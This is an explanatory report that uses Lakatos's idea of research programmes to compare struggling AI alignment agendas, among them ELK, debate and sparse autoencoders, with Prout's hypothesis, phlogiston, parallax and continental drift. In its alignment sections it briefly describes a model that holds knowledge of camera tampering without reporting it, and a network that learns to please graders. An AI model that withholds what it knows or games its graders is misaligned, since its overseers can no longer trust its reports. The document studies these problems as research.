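# Struggling AI alignment agendas compared with scientific programmes that recovered

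## Which alignment agendas are in question, and what does it mean for one to struggle?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable. It is part of AI safety. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field's technical work every year, defines AI safety as work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects".

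The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values (its weights), and train it by rewarding outputs that score well. Nobody can simply inspect the finished weights and see what the network has learned to aim at. A network that has learned to give correct answers may behave identically, for a long time, to one that has learned to give answers its graders like. The difference matters most once the work is too hard for the graders to check.

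Researchers have approached AI alignment through several lines of research, usually called agendas, each with a shared aim, assumptions and methods. This report considers six of them. In each case, some of the people who founded the agenda or worked on it have since cut it back, criticised it or left it.

### Six agendas and what happened to them

Agent foundations is the oldest and most mathematical of these agendas. Its researchers try to define agency, goals and rational decisions precisely enough to state what an aligned agent would be before anyone builds one. Its home was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. By its own account, MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it was parting with the team. Yudkowsky and his colleague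 Nate Soares, who had set the team up, had grown pessimistic about this kind of work bearing fruit "within the relevant timeframes". That August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification in blog posts from about 2016 and then at OpenAI, where he published a first experimental version in 2018 with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. The assistant then learns to imitate this whole process in a single step, and the cycle repeats with the improved assistant. This is a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. The agenda counts as struggling because its founder left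 OpenAI in 2021, set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and took up a different problem there. MIRI reported in the same 2024 newsletter that he had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

Debate also came out of OpenAI, in a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge who could not settle it alone. The method depends on the hope, as Arb Research describes it, that in the limit true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, who were working on debate themselves, described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Researchers still work on debate, including people Arb Research names at Google DeepMind and the British government's AI security institute.

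An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes the world beyond its task. Designers subtract the score from the agent's reward, so that a robot sent for coffee has a reason not to knock over a vase on the way. Stuart Armstrong wrote about low-impact AI in the early 2010s, and from 2018 Victoria Krakovna and Alex Turner separately turned the idea into algorithms. Here too, a leading figure moving on is the sign of trouble. Arb Research lists Turner under a different line of work, which prompts models to misbehave mildly during training to keep them from forming worse habits.

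At ARC, Christiano turned to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced it with the example of a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If someone tampers with the camera, a catastrophic future can look fine on film. The model may hold information that would reveal the tampering, and use it in its predictions, without reporting it. This information is its latent knowledge. The aim is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions about what the model knows by reading its internal activity. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

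ARC has since shifted its effort to related work. Its recent posts concern mechanistic estimates, which are predictions of a network's behaviour deduced from its weights, without assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested practical methods, related to ELK, for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision. It set three realistic challenges and found no technique that did reliably well on them.

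Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the youngest of the six agendas and attracted the most researchers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, had long noticed that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE is a small network meant to undo this overlap. It learns to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, ideally with one recognisable concept per direction. Anthropic and a separate group both published influential SAE results on language models in 2023.

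Two years later the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had put a great deal of work into SAEs, cut back on that work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than a much simpler tool at detecting harmful requests, and that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". By December 2025 the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether, as Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew in advance, and the SAEs recovered 9% of those features.

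### Trouble of different kinds

MIRI's decision about agent foundations was mainly a judgement about time, so it would be a mistake to describe all this as failure. Its leaders judged other alignment research in much the same way. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it very unlikely that the alignment field as a whole would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and held that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at humanity's present level of cognitive ability. Because this pessimism applies to every agenda, it is not evidence against any particular one.

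MIRI stopped supporting Agent Foundations partly because of doubts about that agenda in particular. In a comment under the June newsletter, a MIRI staff member explained that the leadership lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, but added that its existence was good on balance. This was a low estimate of the agenda's chances from people who knew it well, but the staff member didn't identify any theorem that had failed or assumption that had turned out to be false.

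In a second MIRI verdict, Soares wrote in December 2020 that an engineering-heavy research push the institute had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Readers sometimes mistake this for a judgement on agent foundations. During the retrenchment that followed, which MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) dated to late 2020 and 2021, the agent foundations team stayed the same size, although the institute did not try to expand it.

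Departures are even harder to interpret. When a founder leaves, outsiders learn only that he thinks his time is better spent elsewhere, which may be because of a flaw in the old idea, a more attractive new one or a job offer. He can also leave an institution and keep working on its ideas. A recent post from ARC on its current mathematics lists Christiano among the collaborators, years after the ELK report. ELK is the agenda that the word "struggling" fits worst. An ARC researcher wrote that in 2025 the centre was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since the researcher's first internship there in 2022. That progress may never yield a reporter, but the group does not seem to have run out of things to try.

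Negative results are the only events on the list that bear directly on whether an idea is right, and even these need careful interpretation. Korznikov and colleagues put the features into their artificial data themselves, so their 9% result is strong evidence against SAEs as a way of finding features but hardly any evidence against the hypothesis that real networks contain them. The Google DeepMind result also leaves that hypothesis open, because Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs had missed a concept that was present in the model or whether the model had no such single concept. Obfuscated arguments challenge the underlying idea more directly, since they cast doubt on the advantage of truth over falsehood on which debate depends.

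Funding and popularity are poor evidence of whether an agenda works, whether they are rising or falling. Smith and colleagues suspected that their field had over-invested in SAEs during the years of enthusiasm. A decline in the number of researchers working on SAEs is no better evidence of whether they work than the earlier enthusiasm was.

### Lakatos's vocabulary

The most useful terms for sorting such cases come from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science who taught at the London School of Economics. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) starts from the observation that an experiment always tests a theory together with assumptions about the instruments and the starting conditions. A failed prediction therefore shows that at least one of these is false, but not which one.

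Lakatos therefore judged research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core and a plan for developing it. The hard core is the set of assumptions that researchers cannot give up without starting a different programme. The protective belt is the set of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails.

Suppose a home baker believes that bread rises because yeast is alive and gives off gas. This is her hard core. When a loaf comes out flat, she keeps that belief and questions the assumptions in her belt, which are that the packet was fresh, the kitchen warm and the water not too hot. She decides that the water was too hot, which leads her to a new prediction that the same yeast should froth in lukewarm water and lie still in hot. She tries it, and it does. Her change was progressive because it led to a new prediction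 that came true. Now suppose instead that she explains each flat loaf with a different excuse, such as damp air on Monday and a bad bag of flour on Tuesday, and that none of the excuses tells her anything about the next loaf. Her programme is then degenerating, because its changes only accommodate failures she already knows about, even though she is still right about yeast.

Lakatos gave the example of a planet that strays from the orbit Newton's laws predict. The Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling it off course, calculates where that planet must be and builds a bigger telescope to find it. If nothing appears, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it and sends a satellite to look. He never changes Newton's laws, but each proposal can be checked and adds to what the theory predicts. Lakatos required every step to add testable content in this way, and a test to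 come out in the programme's favour at least now and then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme also earns no credit for predicting what its rivals or conventional wisdom already predict.

Alignment agendas fit this scheme imperfectly. Most are attempts to build a method, so their supporters usually predict that the method will work. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a prediction explicit when they reasoned that, if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something possible that simpler methods do not. They compared SAEs with a simpler method on a task where they thought SAEs might have an edge, and the simpler method did better. Whether a programme is degenerating depends on what its supporters change after a failed prediction and whether the change yields any predictions, so one failure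 is not enough. In agent foundations, which produces mostly definitions and theorems, it is hard even to say what would count as a failed prediction.

Degeneration can also be reversed. In a longer essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos allowed that "a little revolution or a creative shift" in a programme's plan may set it moving again. One of his main cases was William Prout's 1815 claim that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, which he described as a programme progressing "in an ocean of anomalies". Anomalies are results that conflict with a programme's predictions. Prout's followers faced them for about a century, and many chemists gave up. Lakatos remarked that such setbacks regularly drive scientists to programmes that offer "cheaper successes" at the time, and he maintained that there had never been a rational reason to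 eliminate Prout's programme.

He wrote that with hindsight, which people judging a current programme don't have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his position, one can seldom say more than that a programme looks unhealthy at present and that its prospects of recovery seem poor. That description would have fitted some programmes that later recovered and others that deserved to be abandoned, and it doesn't specify how long to wait for a recovery.

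If the baker's thermometer reads twenty degrees too low, she will kill the yeast however she varies the recipe, until she gets a better thermometer. Her neighbour, who believes that dough rises with the moon, will also bake flat loaves, but no instrument will help him. It is hard to tell from the loaves alone which baker has a faulty thermometer and which has a false theory. Smith and colleagues had the same difficulty with SAEs, finding it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". The question for each of the six agendas is therefore whether its hard core is wrong or the obstacle lies outside it, in a missing instrument or a false auxiliary assumption.

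## How did Prout's hypothesis and phlogiston look before their fates were known?

In 1815 the English physician William Prout (1785–1850) anonymously published a paper comparing the densities of gases with the weights of their atoms. Chemists could not weigh a single atom, but they could work out relative weights from the proportions in which elements combine. When Prout set hydrogen, the lightest element, at 1, the others came out at whole numbers. To explain this, he suggested in a short correction in 1816 that hydrogen might be the primary matter ancient philosophers had written about, and that every other element might consist of hydrogen packed together.

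Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of classic papers, follows the historian William Brock in separating two claims in Prout's hypothesis. The multiples hypothesis is that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. The protyle hypothesis, from the Greek for "first matter", is that all elements share one building material. Chemists could test the multiples hypothesis directly, and many went on believing in a common material long after those tests had gone badly.

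### Prout's evidence

The best part of the 1815 paper was its calculation of hydrogen's density. Hydrogen is so light that chemists struggled to weigh it, so Prout calculated its density from that of ammonia, a heavier gas. Three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen make two volumes of ammonia. Ammonia is 0.5902 times as dense as air, and Prout took nitrogen to be 0.9722 times as dense as air. This gives hydrogen a density of (2 × 0.5902 − 0.9722) / 3 = 0.0694, and oxygen, at 1.1111, is 16 times as dense. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who later became the hypothesis's most damaging critic, credited Prout with finding this density forty years before anyone measured it accurately.

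The rest of the paper was much weaker. For chlorine, Prout raised the published density of hydrogen chloride gas, arguing that the figures for oxygen and nitrogen had needed a similar correction. This gave him an atomic weight of exactly 36, while the modern value is 35.45. For phosphorus, he chose a figure that suited him and admitted in a footnote that some of his own experiments had given a higher one. The two figures differed by twice the weight of hydrogen, the unit he was trying to detect. According to the notes from Le Moyne College, a one per cent error in his potassium experiment would allow any value from 39 to 41.

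Prout's tables also list the weights that other experimenters had found, so we can check how much of the pattern was there before he rounded. This check takes hydrogen as one eighth of oxygen, as Prout did, and excludes both elements because they set the scale. Of the other twelve elements in his main table, five have experimental weights within 0.1 of a whole number. The number expected by chance is 2.4, and five or more would occur about 7% of the time. In Prout's own column, all twelve weights are whole numbers. A sceptic in 1815 could fairly have said that most of the regularity came from the rounding.

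Lakatos was more generous to Prout, crediting him with knowing about the exceptions and blaming them on impure samples. The closest Prout's paper comes to this is a remark that even well-dried gases still contain some water. Later chemists, rather than Prout, made purification and exact weighing into a research programme.

### Forty years of repairs

Stas recalled in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860) that English chemists had soon accepted the hypothesis almost universally. They relied heavily on analyses by Thomas Thomson of Glasgow, a friend of Prout's who edited the journal that had printed Prout's papers. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the foremost analytical chemist of the time, thought so little of Thomson's work that he advised his contemporaries "to forget that it was ever published". He found no simple relation among the atomic weights, and chemists in Germany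 and France trusted him.

Tests then gave conflicting results. Edward Turner tested the hypothesis for the British Association in 1833 and found it inexact, and a Professor Penny of Glasgow agreed in 1839. Around 1840 Stas and his teacher Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured carbon's atomic weight again and got a whole number. Dumas's experiments on water, published in 1843, also fitted the hypothesis.

Chlorine did not fit Prout's hypothesis of whole-number atomic weights, because careful measurements put its weight near 35.5, about halfway between two whole numbers. Charles Marignac of Geneva concluded in 1843 that the true unit might be half a hydrogen atom. In 1857 Dumas allowed quarters of a hydrogen atom as well.

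These repairs made the hypothesis easier to satisfy. A weight can lie up to 0.5 from the nearest whole number, but at most 0.25 from the nearest permitted value if halves are allowed, and at most 0.125 if quarters are. Neither repair led to a new prediction that later measurements confirmed, so this part of the programme looks degenerating by Lakatos's own definition. Lakatos judged the programme as a whole more favourably because, in his account, Prout's followers kept overturning the accepted theories of how to purify a substance.

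### Stas's verdict and Marignac's reply

Stas said he began his research with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle. He spent his free time on the question for many years. Some of his early results agreed with the principle exactly and others contradicted it, depending on the substances and the method. For publication, he chose elements that chemists knew well and generally regarded as obeying the principle, and he measured each ratio in several ways.

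His measurements were remarkably precise. For example, the amount of common salt that matches 100 parts of silver came out between 54.206 and 54.209 parts every time. The hypothesis required 54.166, a gap about fourteen times the spread of his results. In *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas*, Marignac estimated that the gap was six to eight times the spread in most of the twelve series. He also listed the resulting atomic weights beside the values that Prout's supporters used, on a scale with oxygen at 8.

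| Element | Stas | Prout's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 107.943 | 108 |
| Chlorine | 35.46 | 35.5 |
| Potassium | 39.13 | 39 |
| Sodium | 23.05 | 23 |
| Nitrogen | 14.04 | 14 |
| Sulphur | 16.037 | 16 |
| Lead (from sulphate) | 103.453 | 103.5 |

Even if chlorine and lead are allowed half-multiples of hydrogen's weight, the measured weights do not fit Prout's hypothesis. Stas concluded that Prout's law was "a pure illusion" and that the elements were separate kinds of matter whose weights had no simple relation to one another. Anyone who went by the measurements alone in 1860 would have agreed with him.

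Marignac accepted the measurements. His own, made with much less care, had given almost the same figures, and he expected that better measurements would come no closer to Prout's figures. He still disagreed with the verdict for two reasons.

The first was that Stas might have made the same small error every time. Repeating an analysis of silver nitrate shows that the chemist works carefully, but not that the compound contains its elements in exactly the ratio of their atomic weights. Marignac had found that concentrated sulphuric acid becomes stable only when it contains about one per cent extra water, and he wondered whether other compounds had a smaller excess that nobody had noticed. His suspicion was reasonable, but the problem had a different cause.

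Marignac's other reason, which has held up better, was that the weights missed Prout's values by so little that he could not believe the closeness was accidental. Across nine determinations the average miss was 0.056, whereas weights distributed at random would fall an average of 0.125 from the nearest whole or half number. He compared Prout's law to the gas laws, which physicists kept as the normal rule, subject to some disturbance, even after precise experiments had shown them to be slightly wrong. He suggested that primordial atoms joined into a group might not weigh exactly the sum of its parts, but said he attached no importance to the idea except as an example of a possible disturbance.

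The same paper shows how a defence like this can make a hypothesis untestable. Marignac remarked that the idea of a common matter would be just as probable if its unit were a hundredth or a thousandth of a hydrogen atom. No balance of the time could have contradicted a unit that small.

### The odds against coincidence

Over the next forty years the question stayed open without moving much. *Nineteenth-Century Speculations on the Complexity of the Chemical Elements* counts many of the century's great chemists among those who went on looking for a unity beneath the elements. William Crookes suggested in 1886 that an atomic weight might be an average over atoms of slightly different weights. He went on to propose specific ways of separating them, which turned out to be wrong. James Clerk Maxwell had already argued against any such mixture in 1871. If some hydrogen molecules were heavier than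 others, he reasoned, chemists had the means to separate them, and nobody had managed it. (Hydrogen does have a heavier form, deuterium, which Harold Urey discovered in 1931.)

In 1897 William Ramsay, one of the best chemists of his time, told the British Association that attempts to reduce the atomic weights to a formula were futile. He spent a few sentences of the same speech on the idea that the weights were averages, so chemists already knew of the explanation that proved correct.

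The English physicist Robert Strutt quantified Marignac's impression in *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers* (1901). He calculated that atomic weights would fall this close to whole numbers by chance no more than about once in a thousand times, and took this as strong support for some modified form of Prout's law.

Modern weights make the case far stronger. On today's scale, which sets the commonest kind of carbon atom at exactly 12, sixteen of the first twenty elements have atomic weights within 0.1 of a whole number. The exceptions are boron (10.81), neon (20.18), magnesium (24.305) and chlorine (35.45). The band within 0.1 of a whole number covers a fifth of all possible values, so chance predicts four hits out of twenty. The probability of sixteen or more is the sum of C(20, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(20−k) for k from 16 to 20, where C(20, k) is the number of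 ways to choose k elements out of twenty:

- k = 16: 4,845 × 0.2^16 × 0.8^4 = 1.301 × 10⁻⁸
- k = 17: 1,140 × 0.2^17 × 0.8^3 = 0.077 × 10⁻⁸
- k = 18, 19 and 20 together: 0.003 × 10⁻⁸

The total is 1.38 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1.4 in 100 million. The figure depends somewhat on the cutoff, which potassium (39.098) only just meets, and on the choice of scale, but neither comes close to explaining odds this low. With the weights of 1815, the odds for Prout were the 7 in 100 worked out above.

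A calculation of this kind can show that the pattern has a cause, but not what the cause is or why chlorine should be an exception.

### Isotopes

The explanation came from research on radioactivity. Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues found that radioactive elements turn into one another, and that some of the products had different atomic weights but behaved as the same element in every chemical test. Rutherford's former collaborator Frederick Soddy named such substances isotopes and later said, in a lecture that Le Moyne College quotes, that their atoms have "identical outsides but different insides". Lead was a convincing example, because pure samples from radioactive and ordinary sources were chemically indistinguishable but differed in atomic weight by more than experimental error.

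Soddy's isotopes belonged to the heavy, radioactive end of the periodic table. Neon was the first test of whether ordinary light elements were mixtures too. J. J. Thomson found signs that neon, whose accepted atomic weight was 20.2, contained atoms weighing about 20 and 22. By 1913, an attempt to separate them by diffusion had produced a density difference of 0.7 per cent after thousands of operations, but the war then interrupted the work.

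Francis Aston returned to the problem in Cambridge with a new instrument, the mass spectrograph. An electrical discharge charges gas atoms, and narrow slits shape them into a thin beam. An electric field bends the beam and spreads it out, and a magnet then bends it back. This brings all particles with the same ratio of mass to charge to the same point on a photographic plate, so each mass leaves its own line.

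Aston reported in *The Constitution of the Elements* (1919) that chlorine consists of at least two isotopes, weighing 35 and 37. Compounds containing the lighter isotope left lines three or four times as strong as those containing the heavier one. A mixture of three parts of the lighter to one of the heavier averages (3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5, close to the figure that had troubled chemists since the 1840s. In *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* (1920), Aston noted that the plate showed no trace of a line at 35.46, so Stas had accurately measured an average. By then Aston had examined eighteen elements, and every atom he had weighed had a whole-number mass to within one part in a thousand, except hydrogen, at 1.008.

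That exception matters because hydrogen was supposed to be the unit. Dividing the modern weights of the first twenty elements by 1.008 gives only five values within 0.1 of a whole number, including hydrogen's own, and we would expect four by chance. Prout's hypothesis therefore fails if taken literally as a claim about multiples of hydrogen. Stas had come close to noticing this. His weights for nitrogen and for ammonium, which has four more hydrogen atoms, differed by 4.02 instead of 4, and he suspected that the accepted weight of hydrogen was wrong.

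Physicists now explain the whole numbers by the makeup of the nucleus. It contains protons, which are hydrogen nuclei, and neutrons, which weigh almost the same and which James Chadwick discovered in 1932. When these particles bind, they release energy and so lose a little mass. An atom of iron-56 weighs about 0.9 per cent less than 56 hydrogen atoms. Marignac was right when he guessed in passing in 1860 that a group might weigh slightly less or more than its parts.

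The idea that survived is that atoms of different elements share their main constituents, which explains why their atomic weights are close to whole numbers. Stas was right that the atomic weights of the elements, as chemists then understood an element, have no common divisor. Lakatos traced the error to a hidden assumption that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Dropping that assumption required redefining "pure element." He also observed that the correction came as a by-product of a distant research programme. Prout's followers could have tried to separate atoms physically, for instance with powerful centrifuges, but did not.

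### Phlogiston in 1770

Phlogiston theory had far better evidence in 1770 than Prout's hypothesis had in 1815. Georg Stahl, a German physician and chemist, had developed the theory early in the eighteenth century. According to the theory, metals and things that burn contain a substance called phlogiston. Burning releases it into the air, and a metal heated in air loses its phlogiston and becomes a calx, the powder modern chemists call an oxide. Heating the calx with charcoal brings the metal back, as Mapping Ignorance's *Is water H₂O?* describes. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so chemists thought it was rich in phlogiston and gave some to the calx.

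Phlogiston theory gave a single account of burning, rusting and smelting. It also explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air inside could take up only so much phlogiston. *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea* adds acidity, respiration and plant growth to the list of things the theory explained. The geologist James Hutton proposed a cycle in which plants take up phlogiston from sunlight, and some of it ends up buried as coal and fuels volcanoes.

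Phlogiston theory also had a late experimental success. By the 1780s several chemists thought that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was phlogiston. If so, a calx should absorb it and turn back into metal. When Joseph Priestley heated a calx of lead in the gas with a burning lens, the calx absorbed the gas and turned back into lead.

The main anomaly was that metals gain weight when calcined, although losing phlogiston should make them lighter. A hundred grams of lead, fully turned to litharge, become nearly 108. Chemists had known of such gains since the seventeenth century, but the problem became hard to ignore after 1772, when Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general gain weight this way.

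Defenders of phlogiston tried several repairs. Guyton suggested that phlogiston was lighter than air and buoyed up the metal that contained it. A few later chemists said it had negative weight. Neither idea led anyone to a new result. A more serious repair was to suppose that something entered the metal as the phlogiston left. Richard Kirwan thought it was fixed air (carbon dioxide), and Henry Cavendish thought it was water. Cavendish wrote in 1784 that it would be very hard to decide by experiment between his account and the new French one. He kept phlogiston because he thought it explained the facts at least as well.

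### How Lavoisier's system took over

Antoine Lavoisier developed the French account. In 1774 he heated tin in a sealed vessel and found that the total weight did not change. When he opened the vessel, air rushed in, and the weight of this air roughly matched what the tin had gained. The tin had taken up part of the air in the vessel. With mercury, he could run the process in both directions. When he heated mercury gently in air, it formed a red calx and the volume of the air shrank. When he heated the calx more strongly, it gave off a gas in which candles burned brightly, and mixing that gas with the leftover air restored something like ordinary air. Lavoisier called the gas oxygen, while Priestley, who had made it earlier, called it dephlogisticated air.

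Lavoisier could use oxygen to explain what phlogiston had explained, by reversing the process. A burning body takes up oxygen, where Stahl had it giving off phlogiston. Charcoal restores a metal by removing oxygen from the calx. A candle in a closed jar goes out when the oxygen runs low. Oxygen also explained Priestley's experiment with lead calx. The hydrogen combines with oxygen from the calx to form water, which Priestley had at first overlooked because he was working over water. In each case the weights added up without a substance of negative weight.

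Phlogiston theory had explained why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contain the same ingredient, and Lavoisier's system left the resemblance unexplained. To explain the heat of a fire, he needed caloric, a weightless fluid that he listed among the elements and that physicists later dropped. He was also wrong that all acids contain oxygen. A chemist in 1785 was therefore comparing two theories with known faults, but Lavoisier's could account for the weights simply, while phlogiston theory needed a special explanation for each case.

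### Was phlogiston dropped too early?

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, disputes the usual account, in which most chemists switched to Lavoisier's side between 1772, when Lavoisier began forming his views, and 1789, when he published his textbook. Chang told Chemistry World that many respected chemists never joined Lavoisier. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* he argues that no theory of scientific method has explained the sudden conversion that philosophers believe took place.

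Chang goes further in his book *Is Water H₂O?* (2012). According to a review by the historian Gordin, Chang finds no good reasons, by eighteenth-century or modern standards, for abandoning phlogiston in favour of oxygen. He thinks chemistry would have gained by keeping both systems. Phlogiston represented things that Lavoisier's chemistry left out. A metal does lose something when it combines with oxygen, namely electrons, and smelting gives them back. A list of ingredients by weight also omits the energy released by burning. The LessWrong post *lost in innovation the case of phlogiston*, which draws on Chang, claims that dropping the theory delayed chemists' understanding of energy and electrons by decades.

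A published reply to Chang notes that many of phlogiston's leading defenders identified it with hydrogen in the late eighteenth century, and that this identification was fairly well established by the early nineteenth. The reply accepts that chemists could rationally have kept phlogiston, but argues that dropping it was just as rational and that the benefits Chang expects from keeping it were unlikely.

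This seems the stronger position. Hydrogen is a gas that chemists can collect and weigh, and most metals do not contain it. Chemists who went on using "phlogiston" as a name for hydrogen would have had no particular reason to look for electrons. Phlogiston does resemble electrons, but people could see this only after physicists had discovered electrons by other means. Chang does establish that phlogiston's defenders were not being foolish in 1785, and that a theory can be wrong about its central substance and still include questions that its successor leaves out.

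### The missing parallax

In a book published in 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift, called parallax, and found none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes Copernican astronomy as born "refuted". The Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible.

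Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the late sixteenth century, had a strong answer to that. A middling star looked to him about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) wide. If it were so distant that the Earth's whole orbit would span less than an arcminute when seen from there, the star would have to be wider than that orbit, or more than two hundred times the width of the Sun. Every ordinary star would have to be at least this big. The geometry was sound, and the conclusion was hard to accept on the evidence of the time.

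The mistake was in the observation. Stars are so far away that they are effectively points, and the discs people saw came from the way light spreads in the eye or a telescope. An early hint came in the 1630s, when Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of some stars. The Moon takes about two minutes to move one arcminute, so a star as wide as Tycho estimated should have faded gradually, but the stars vanished at once. George Airy worked out the optics of the false disc in 1835.

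Three years later Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni at about a third of an arcsecond, roughly the width of a small coin seen from thirteen kilometres. By then almost all astronomers already accepted that the Earth orbits the Sun. The Copernican programme had produced Kepler's orbits and, through them, much of the evidence for Newton's gravity. In 1728 James Bradley, while searching for parallax, had also found a different yearly shift in the stars, caused by the Earth's motion.

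### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since moved apart. He had good and varied evidence. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and rock formations continue from one to the other. Fossils of the same land plants and freshwater reptiles are found on both sides of the Atlantic, and ancient glaciers left marks in places that are now tropical.

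Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk, although continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath the oceans and should not sink into it. But Wegener had no adequate explanation for what moved the continents. He suggested a weak force connected with the Earth's rotation and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too small to push continents through solid ocean floor. Wegener also relied on position measurements that put Greenland's movement away from Europe at metres a year, when the true rate is about two centimetres.

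Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism around 1930, in which slow currents in the hot rock of the Earth's mantle carry the continents. Nobody could test it then, and few geologists adopted it. The decisive evidence came from the sea floor after the Second World War. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes on either side of mid-ocean ridges as a record of new crust forming at the ridges and spreading outwards. Within a few years most geologists accepted that the continents had moved. The continents travel with the ocean floor as parts of the same plates, rather than ploughing through it as Wegener had imagined.

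## Which signs tell a dormant idea from a mistaken one?

Everyone now knows that Prout's hypothesis and continental drift recovered and that phlogiston did not. To help with a research agenda that is still in trouble, a sign has to be something people could have checked at the time. The historical cases suggest five questions of this kind:

1. Is there a measured regularity that rival theories leave unexplained?
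2. Can anyone name the obstacle, and does it lie outside the hard core, in an instrument or an auxiliary theory?
3. Do repairs to the protective belt yield new predictions that come true?
4. Has a rival taken over the idea's successes?
5. If the idea returns, does its hard core return, or only its name?

People can't answer the last question until someone claims that the idea is back, but they can usually answer it before the dispute over that claim is settled.

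The table gives answers for Prout's hypothesis as of 1901, about a decade before chemists knew of isotopes, and for phlogiston as of 1785, when Lavoisier's system was complete enough to compare with it. Only the last row uses knowledge from after those dates.

| Question | Prout's hypothesis, 1901 | Phlogiston, 1785 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained regularity? | Yes, atomic weights crowd near whole numbers | Weak: metals resemble one another, but nobody had measured this |
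| Obstacle outside the hard core? | Suspected (weights might be averages), without separate evidence | Suspected (something else enters the metal), without separate evidence |
| Repairs that predict? | No | Once, when hydrogen turned a calx into metal |
| Successes taken over? | No | Mostly |
| Hard core returns? | Mostly | No, electrons only resemble phlogiston |

The unexplained regularity and the takeover by a rival distinguish dormant ideas from mistaken ones well. The obstacle doesn't distinguish them at all, and judging by repairs would have meant backing phlogiston, which was mistaken.

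### How each question can mislead

A regularity can be real and precise without leading to a deeper theory. In the 1760s and 1770s the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. With the Earth's distance as 1, the rule is 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. It fitted the known planets and predicted others at 2.8 and 19.6. Astronomers then found Uranus at 19.2 and the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.8. So in 1801 the rule described an unexplained regularity and had made new predictions that came true. But it puts Neptune, discovered in 1846, at 38.8, and the planet is at 30.1. Nobody has derived the rule from physics, and many astronomers regard it as a coincidence.

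Naming an outside obstacle is easy because, as Lakatos stressed, we can't tell from a failed prediction alone which of the assumptions behind it is false. Cavendish named one for phlogiston when he supposed that water entered a metal as its phlogiston left. A named obstacle should therefore count only if it is supported by evidence that does not depend on the idea it would rescue. Horrocks had such evidence when he saw stars vanish instantly behind the Moon, which indicated that their visible discs were false regardless of whether the Earth moves. Prout's supporters got similar evidence only when chemists weighed lead from different sources.

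The boundary of the hard core can also be unclear. Leslie Allan (2016) points out in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal* that Lakatos admitted historians can reconstruct a programme's hard core only with hindsight. Supporters can therefore move a claim out of the core after it has failed. The best protection is to write the core down beforehand, in the supporters' own words.

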